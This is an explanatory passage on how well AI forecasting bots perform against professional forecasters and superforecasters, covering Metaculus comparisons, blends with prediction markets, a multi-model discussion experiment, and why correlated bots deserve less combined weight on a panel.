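AI systems now forecast well enough for an organiser to consider adding them to a panel. Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots, AI systems that forecast without human help, on 99 questions that resolved in the first five months of 2026. It scored each question by dividing the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals', taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 100. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. A year earlier they had averaged −20.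 On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 18% lower than the professionals', and −1.25 means it was about 1% lower. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

The *AIA Forecaster* report had already claimed parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. Most of that evidence comes from questions that had already resolved, so an AI system could find the answers while searching the web. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date, and their checks suggested this had little effect on the score.

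The researchers also combined the AI system's forecasts with prediction market prices, a test more relevant to a mixed panel. On a set of hard questions, the AI system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but a blend that gave the AI system a third of the weight scored 0.106. The AI system improved the blend despite being the weaker forecaster, because its errors differed from the market's. On an easier set, the AI system scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and a blend of the two 0.079, slightly worse than the AI system alone.

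Most of these questions resolved within months, so it is as unclear for AI systems as for superforecasters whether their skill extends to the long-run future of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander judges the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart, but is less sure of the bots on long-term and unusual events. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is campaigning for such a treaty, decided that this was probably not the kind of question AI systems forecast well. He admits that this was the first time their answer had seriously challenged his worldview.

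A panel that adds several AI systems can use different models or copies of the best one. Schneider and Schramm formed groups of three AI systems and gave them 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others used three copies of one model. In half of the conditions all three members received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part of it. The members forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The table gives the log score of each group's median forecast.

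| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Identical models | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Identical models | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Discussion improved the scores of the mixed groups by about 4% and had no measurable effect on the identical ones. This fits the idea that a second opinion helps only if it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. But only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have remained so under the usual correction for running four tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The background information also didn't make the models' first forecasts more accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether discussion helps by pooling what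 each member knows.

Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the professionals, compared with −4.5 for its best bot alone, but larger teams did worse as they took in weaker bots. Many of the bots also rely on the same models. Nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

An organiser who gives each bot one vote could let a single model determine half of a panel's forecast. If the errors of ten bots had a correlation of 0.8 with one another (an invented figure), averaging their forecasts would reduce random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters. Ten such bots should have a combined weight much closer to one person's than to ten people's.
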